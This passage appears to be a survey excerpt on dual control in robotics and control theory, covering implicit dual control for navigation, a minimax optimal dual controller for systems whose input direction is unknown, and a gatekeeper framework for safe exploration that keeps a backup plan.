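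Rewarding a system explicitly for learning can waste effort. *Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) criticises an earlier method that always tries to reduce uncertainty, even when this does not affect performance. The implicit approach accounts for how future information will affect the task when planning, so the robot explores only when the information should improve its performance. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so practical methods approximate it.

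*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution for a class of systems with one input. The solution covers unstable systems in which the direction of the input's effect is unknown, such as a motor that a technician may have connected backwards. No single gain works for both directions. The controller adds a random component to its command while the data are insufficient, then acts on its estimate as if it were correct. In one simulation, it did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile, randomized its command for one step, and quickly learned the input's effect.

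The proof bounds the total effect that disturbances can have on the system in the worst case. It requires the designer to know how the system moves without input, and it does not guarantee that the state stays within a hard limit at every step, which a robot near a wall also needs.

*A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025) adds such constraints to the planning problem. The robot always has a backup plan and compares each exploratory plan with it. It commits to an exploratory plan only if that plan is expected to reduce uncertainty and keep the mission within a fixed budget. Otherwise, it follows the backup.
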